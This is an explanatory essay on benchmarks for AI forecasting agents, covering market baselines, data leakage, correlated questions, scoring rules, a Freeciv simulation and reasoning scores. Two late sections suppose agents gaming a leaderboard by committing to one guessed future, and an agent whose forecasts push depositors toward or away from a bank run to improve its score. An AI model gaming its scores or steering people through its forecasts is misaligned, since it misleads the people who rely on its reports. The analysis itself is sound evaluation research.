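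In some replays, agents trail the market, which conflicts less with the live results than it seems to. Most of ForecastBench's entrants also do worse than the market price, even though they can see it. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically score 51.5 on the index without the price, barely above a constant guess, and 68.1 with it. They would score 70.9 by repeating the price. Replays such as ForecastGym hide the price, which makes their task harder than the one ForecastBench's entrants face, but agents that can search should depend less on the price than these baseline models do.

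The winning live systems also differ from the agents in most replays. They usually combine several forecasts, draw on more than one source and correct their probabilities afterwards. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that such additions improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialized forecasters. A replay that runs five or ten models in one simple harness therefore tests agents that are more like an ordinary live entrant than like the ten best of 274. ForecastGym restricts its models further by not letting them choose their own searches.

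Results from different years differ partly because they come from different generations of models. The professionals' lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 had nearly disappeared by the following spring, so a replay of models from early 2025 provides little evidence about the bots of late 2026. Model generation doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because ForecastGym's models were current in September 2026 and still trailed the market.

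Nobody has yet separated these effects in a single experiment. Metaculus could do so by asking its professionals and the best bots FutureSim's kind of question about future events, once with answer options and once without, and recording any market price.

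## What the benchmarks share, and how much a score can support

All the replays described so far depend on hiding a known outcome from the agent. Their questions and evidence come from different sources, so the most likely way for the outcome to leak also differs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Evidence | How time moves | Human baseline | Main leakage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Written from news of the outcome | None, or a few earlier articles | One date per question | None in the main scores | Hints in the questions |
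| FutureSim | Written from news of the outcome | Frozen news archive | Day by day for three months | Market prices for a few questions | Hints in the questions |
| BTF-2 and BTF-3 | Written before the event | Pages saved in advance | One date per question | None in the main scores | Google's present-day ranking |
| Hindcast | Polymarket | Frozen Reddit archive | One date per market in the main test | Market price | Markets chosen by outcome |
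| Forecast-Dojo | Polymarket | Frozen news archive | Three to ten fixed dates | Market price | Filters that depend on the outcome |
| Agentic Time Machine | Past FutureX questions | Web, with a filter that knows the answer | One date per question | None in the main scores | Pages the filter misses, and the filter's own tilt |
| FABench | Calendars, news and Polymarket | News archive and screened web | One date for all questions | Market price on 54 questions | Later text on web pages |
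| ForecastGym | Polymarket and Kalshi | Searches recorded while questions were open | Every two days for up to two weeks | Market price | Outcomes learned by later models |

No row is free of risk, even where the questions come from prediction markets or the searches were recorded in advance.

### Level with the market, or behind it

Three of these benchmarks compare average scores for agents with average scores for the market price, and the results conflict.

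| | FABench | Forecast-Dojo | ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a market price | 54 | 230 | 144 |
| Best ranked model against the market | 2.7 points ahead on the Brier Index | 0.546 to the market's 0.498 (0 to 2, lower is better) | 0.217 to the market's 0.176 (0 to 1, lower is better) |
| Trading activity | No minimum | Regular trades on most days | A mix of quiet and busy markets |
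| Time left | Median of 62 days on the full set | Many weeks to two days | Two weeks at most |
| What agents can search | News archive and screened web | News archive | Nothing; they read saved results |

On FABench, six of the eight models finished between 1.8 points behind the market and 2.7 points ahead. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. If an agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points on questions that traders put near 50 percent, it scores about 0.15 better or worse than the market on each question, depending on the outcome. Over 54 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√54, or about 0.02. The 95 percent margin is therefore about 0.04 either way, or almost 5 points on the Brier Index.

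A test that small could easily miss a gap like the one in ForecastGym, where the four ranked models trailed the market by 0.022 to 0.046 across all dates. Having eight models on FABench doesn't help much, because they all answered the same 54 questions, and if traders were unlucky on those questions, every model would look better against the market.

FABench's markets were probably also easier to match. Of the 54 questions, 33 came directly from Polymarket, with no minimum trading volume. The median market among them had only $10,400 in trades over its whole life, including trades made after the simulated date. A price in such a market may reflect the opinions of very few people. Agents wrote the other 21 questions, which were then paired with Polymarket contracts, but 19 of those contracts had a different settling source or a different rule for postponements, so their prices were forecasts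 of slightly different questions. Forecast-Dojo's filters have the opposite effect, because its trading rule removes more upsets than expected results and so makes the market look more accurate.

Limited search access is a good explanation for part of ForecastGym's gap. Its models could not run their own searches, and FABench's models all trailed the market without search, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. Search access is a weak explanation for Forecast-Dojo's gap, because agents there could make up to 400 tool calls per forecast. Their archive came from Common Crawl News, as did most of FABench's, and FABench's agents got about four fifths of their total gain from search with that kind of archive alone.

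The time left before the deadline probably matters too. *TimeSeek* found that models do best against a market soon after it opens, and FABench's questions had much more time left before their deadlines than ForecastGym's. Newer models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second overall on FABench but trailed the market by 0.044 on ForecastGym's last dates.

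The three results are therefore compatible. There is fairly good evidence that agents trail heavily traded markets in the weeks before they close, but only weak evidence that they match thinly traded ones two months ahead. Wang and colleagues tested three models on a larger set of 300 Polymarket questions posed in March 2026, but published no market score for it. Adding the market prices would reduce the margin of error by more than half, and sorting the markets by trading volume would show whether agents do better against thinly traded ones.

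### One history, many questions

That margin of error assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, which is rarely true of questions from the same few months. FABench includes the earnings of 45 large American companies, 28 American economic statistics and 20 market prices, all forecast from July 1, 2026. Even with only one main question per family of events, a strong summer for the economy would push many of those answers the same way, and an agent that happened to be optimistic would look skilled on dozens of questions.

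Statisticians measure this loss of information with an effective sample size. If an agent answers *N* questions and its scores on any two of them have an average correlation of *ρ*, the average score is only as precise as one from

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. A correlation of 0.02 would be hard to notice, but it would make FABench's 287 questions worth about 43. Adding more questions from the same period hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 50 in this case. Comparing two agents question by question removes the luck they share. It doesn't remove the luck of an agent whose general outlook happened to suit the period.

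Running the agent again doesn't solve this problem either. Ye and colleagues ran each model four times on Forecast-Dojo's 797 test dates, which gave 3,188 forecasts per model. GPT-5.5's average score with research tools had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the four runs. That measures how consistently GPT-5.5 performs on the same questions and news, but not how it would have scored if a close vote had gone the other way or a ceasefire had collapsed, because all 3,188 forecasts concern the same 230 events from one spring. In their analysis of how forecasts improve over time, Ye and colleagues do resample events instead of runs, which gives a better margin of error but still treats the events as independent.

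### Winning by committing to a guess

Correlated questions can also give a worse forecaster the higher score. For example, if one fair coin flip decided every answer in a benchmark, all the questions would resolve Yes on heads and No on tails.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

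The honest forecaster always scores 0.25. The one who commits to heads scores much worse on average but beats the honest one half the time. If a third forecaster commits to tails by giving heads a 0.1 chance, the honest one never has the best score.

Paleka and colleagues give a realistic example in which a forecaster in September 2024 has to predict American politics and economics in 2025, and many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A good forecaster works out the chances under each winner and averages them, but one who only wants to top the leaderboard should pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

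The effect persists when the questions are less closely linked. In their mathematical example, a hidden coin flip sets the chance of Yes at either two thirds or one third for every question. A forecaster who always answers two thirds has an expected Brier score of about 0.22 or 0.33, depending on the coin, which averages to 0.28. A forecaster who honestly answers 0.5 again scores 0.25 every time. The first forecaster beats the honest one about 43 percent of the time with ten questions and about 48 percent with a hundred, because the hidden coin increasingly determines the result as questions are added.

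The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning, not the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether language models behave this way, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. Even without such a strategy, if a benchmark tests thirty models with different biases, the top one is likely to have a bias that suited the period, and its score will overstate its skill.

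The remedy is to test over several separate periods. In the coin example, suppose each period has its own flip and the bold forecaster makes a new guess for each. To beat 0.25 on average, the forecaster has to guess right in more than 70 percent of the periods. The chance of that is 50 percent with one period, 31 percent with four and about 5 percent with ten. It would also help to report how much an agent's score varies between periods, so that readers can judge the agent as investors judge a fund, by its risk as well as its return.

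For results from different periods to count as separate tests, each period needs its own simulated date. If an agent forecasts all of 2025 from September 2024, dividing the questions into quarters doesn't create four separate tests, because the outcome of the same upcoming election affects every quarter.

This remedy conflicts with the defense against training-data leakage. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, so by early December only about five months of later events were available for testing. A tester could divide those months into a few short periods, but would then learn little about forecasts half a year ahead. Older models allow more periods but matter less to anyone choosing a model today.

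### Copied forecasts and skewed topics

A model can seem to match human forecasters because its training data includes their forecasts. On the play-money market Manifold, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they posted their reasons. A model trained on those pages could repeat the crowd's estimate without any forecasting skill. This can also distort comparisons between models, since one may have been trained on more of these discussions than another.

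FABench blocks prediction-market sites and ForecastGym hides the question's own price, but the evidence in both still includes human forecasts, such as analysts' predictions quoted in the news. Removing all of these forecasts would make the test less realistic, since a sensible human forecaster would read them too.

Paleka and colleagues suggest showing the agent the market price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price, so an agent that copies the price gets no credit. This test is better for someone who already has access to the market. Hiding the price is better for testing whether an agent could forecast events that have no market, which include most of what businesses and governments want to know.

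The mix of topics can matter as much as the human baseline. Sports made up more than 90 percent of the candidate questions that Tao and colleagues found on both Polymarket and Kalshi. They used quotas to reduce the combined share of sports and culture to 73 percent of the final set. About half of the 6,402 questions counted from ForecastBench, the live test, came from a single database of armed conflicts. Those questions follow two templates, one of which is whether a country will have more violent events in the next 30 days than its recent average.

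A skewed test can still measure a general skill. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, contains many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn visual features that work on other images. Paleka and colleagues accept this example but see little evidence that forecasting skill carries over in the same way.

FABench's results partly support their caution. Averaged over the eight models, search raised the Brier Index by 5.4 points on culture and 4.3 on finance but lowered it by 0.7 on geopolitics. The average gain across all topics was 3.4 points. If geopolitics made up half the questions, roughly as in FutureSim, the gain would be about 1.5. This estimate is very uncertain because FABench has just 15 questions on geopolitics, but it shows how easily the choice of topics could change a conclusion about whether search helps. Reporting scores by topic would let readers apply their own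 weights.

### Rare events and wrong records

The Brier score gives little credit for skill on rare events, and it barely penalizes large relative errors in their probabilities. An agent that puts a 5 percent risk at 0.5 percent is wrong by a factor of ten, which could ruin an insurer, but the error adds only 0.045², or about 0.002, to its expected penalty. Giving a fair coin a 54.5 percent chance of heads adds the same amount.

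The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes the tenfold error about 17 times as heavily as the small one. It would be the more useful score on a benchmark about pandemics or bank failures.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to wrongly recorded outcomes. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used a search-based tool to settle questions for their consistency tests, 1 to 5 percent of the answers were wrong. Polymarket has also settled some markets in ways that traders disputed. If 2 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event with a true probability of 0.5 percent will be recorded as Yes about 2.5 percent of the time. A forecast of the true probability will then score worse on average than a forecast of 2.5 percent, by 0.0004 on the Brier score and by 0.02, or 50 times as much, on the logarithmic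 score.

This gives forecasters a reason to avoid extreme probabilities even when they are justified. Paleka and colleagues work out how far to go when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share *η* of the outcomes is wrong. A forecaster who limits every forecast to a fixed range gets the best logarithmic score by never going below

2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

or above one minus that amount. With 2 percent of outcomes wrong, the limits are 3.8 and 96.2 percent. Such a forecaster could never warn that a 1 percent risk had fallen to one in a thousand.

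Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol with its notebook did worse than the market on both the Brier and logarithmic scores, typically giving the actual outcome about 10 percent less probability than traders did. For rare events, the recorded outcomes need careful checking whichever score is used, because a few events wrongly recorded as having happened could outnumber the real ones.

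### A strategy game with more than one future

A replay has only one recorded future, so it cannot test what would have happened if a government had acted differently. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this limit by replacing the real world with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight each other. (This is not the Lee who co-wrote *TimeSeek*.)

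The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with maps, tables and a list of events. The software then plays on, and the forecaster has to predict the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one game, a civilization called Komi has 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster must predict whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240. The forecaster answers 4,655 yes-or-no questions like this one and gives a range of numbers for 2,310 others. The answers can't be found on the web, and no model could have learned them in training.

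The nine models in the main comparison read the reports almost perfectly but predicted future events poorly. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1, the best, to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst. The average score was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for forecasts 150 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always forecasting 0.5.

Because the researchers can copy a saved game, they can also score conditional forecasts. They change one thing in the copy, for example by switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue. A model forecasts the outcome with and without information about the change, and the researchers compare both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. The information improved the Brier scores of all nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062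 for the gold.

Another test with Claude Opus 4.5 checked whether the word "if" alone affects the forecasts. The model scored 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, close to its normal 0.169, but 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of the condition. That is reasonable, but 0.360 is a very poor score. It would be consistent with the reported gains if the switch changed the game a great deal and the models adjusted their forecasts only a little.

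The game also produces disasters often enough to reveal errors in forecasting them, which would take decades with real financial collapses. A civilization's treasury should fall below the 10th percentile of a model's forecast one time in ten. At the two longest horizons, it fell below it about half the time.

For now, though, correlated outcomes are a bigger problem for ForecastBench-Sim than for the replays. Its thousands of questions come from only 11 games, or more than 400 yes-or-no questions per game, and a single war could settle many of them. Lee and colleagues propose restarting the same game many times with different random numbers, which only a simulation allows, and comparing the forecast with the share of runs in which the event happened. In the coin example, that share would be close to 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 would then have almost no error, while a forecast of 0.9 would have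 a squared error of about 0.16 every time, so the bolder forecast would no longer win.

Forecasting a game of Freeciv differs from forecasting real events. The game's rules are fixed, its computer players follow simple scripts, and the forecaster never has to search for evidence. Across 30 models, rankings on the yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's questions from public databases. They correlated at 0.48 with an index of general AI ability, so the agreement with ForecastBench may reflect overall ability more than any specific skill at forecasting. The human results are of little use for comparison so far, because the combined forecast of ten volunteers on 24 numeric questions did no better than spreading probability evenly over the options.

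### Scoring the evidence and the reasoning

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores the evidence and the reasoning as well as the outcome, because an agent can be right for bad reasons or wrong after sound research. The benchmark is a replay with 345 questions, 248 from news articles and 97 from Polymarket. The agent works from a stored collection of articles, and the software hides anything dated on or after the simulated date.

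After a question has resolved, a language-model agent collects articles and explains why the event turned out as it did. A second agent turns the explanation into a diagram of dated events linked by cause and effect, which the researchers use as a reference.

- Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the reference.
- Key-event recall is the share of the reference's five most influential events that appear in the forecaster's own diagram, with a similar description and a date within a week.

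The main tests used six models on 120 questions. Chi and colleagues left out a question for any model whose knowledge cutoff came after the question's start date.

| What the agent had | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | | |
| Diagram only | 56.6% | | 4.9% |
| Search only | 68.8% | 62.9% | |
| Search and diagram | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and diagram, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
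| Live web, after the event | 88.8% | | 10.5% |

Search improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but requiring a diagram seems to have reduced that gain. In the last row, agents that could look up the answer were by far the most accurate, yet they recovered fewer of the key events than agents working from the day before. A separate score for reasoning could therefore be useful.

Among agents with both search and a diagram, correct forecasts had a source precision of 62.6 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for incorrect ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that good grounding is associated with correct answers, but there are two simpler explanations. Well-covered events may be easier both to research and to predict. The agent that built the reference also had access to the outcome, so it may have selected more articles that pointed toward that outcome. A forecasting agent that read those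 articles would be more likely to give the right answer and would also get a higher source score. Researchers could test the second explanation by having an agent without access to the outcome choose the reference sources.

The reference contains many errors. When people checked 492 of its events, they accepted 68 percent and rejected 23 percent because the event was invented, had the wrong date or did not match its source. They could not decide on the rest. Low recall is also partly unavoidable, since some key events may have happened after the simulated date, and a forecaster could only have guessed at them. The scores for evidence and reasoning are therefore more useful for finding where an agent went wrong than for ranking agents whose results are close.

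### Forecasts that change what they predict

All of these tests assume that a forecast has no effect on the event. This is true in a replay, because the event is already over, but it may not hold once people act on an agent's forecasts. A warning that a strike is likely may push both sides to settle, and a warning that a bank is about to fail may cause a run that makes it fail.

When a forecast can influence the event it predicts, the Brier score can reward dishonesty. Suppose depositors read an agent's forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the real chance of a run rises steadily from 20 percent if the agent forecasts 0 percent to 80 percent if it forecasts 100 percent. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50 percent, which has an expected score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both have an expected score of 0.20, and lower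 scores are better. The agent would therefore score better by calming depositors or alarming them as much as it can than by forecasting honestly.

A replay cannot show whether an agent would behave like this. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms for FutureSim. Trading simulations have a milder version of it. ForecastGym's simulated trader never stakes more than a dollar at a time, so it is reasonable to assume its trades would not move the price. That assumption would fail for a trader staking thousands of dollars in one of FABench's less active markets.

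However, recorded outcomes have an advantage for training because the agent cannot change them. It can improve its score only by predicting them better or by exploiting flaws in the test. An agent rewarded on live outcomes could also learn to influence events if enough people followed its forecasts.
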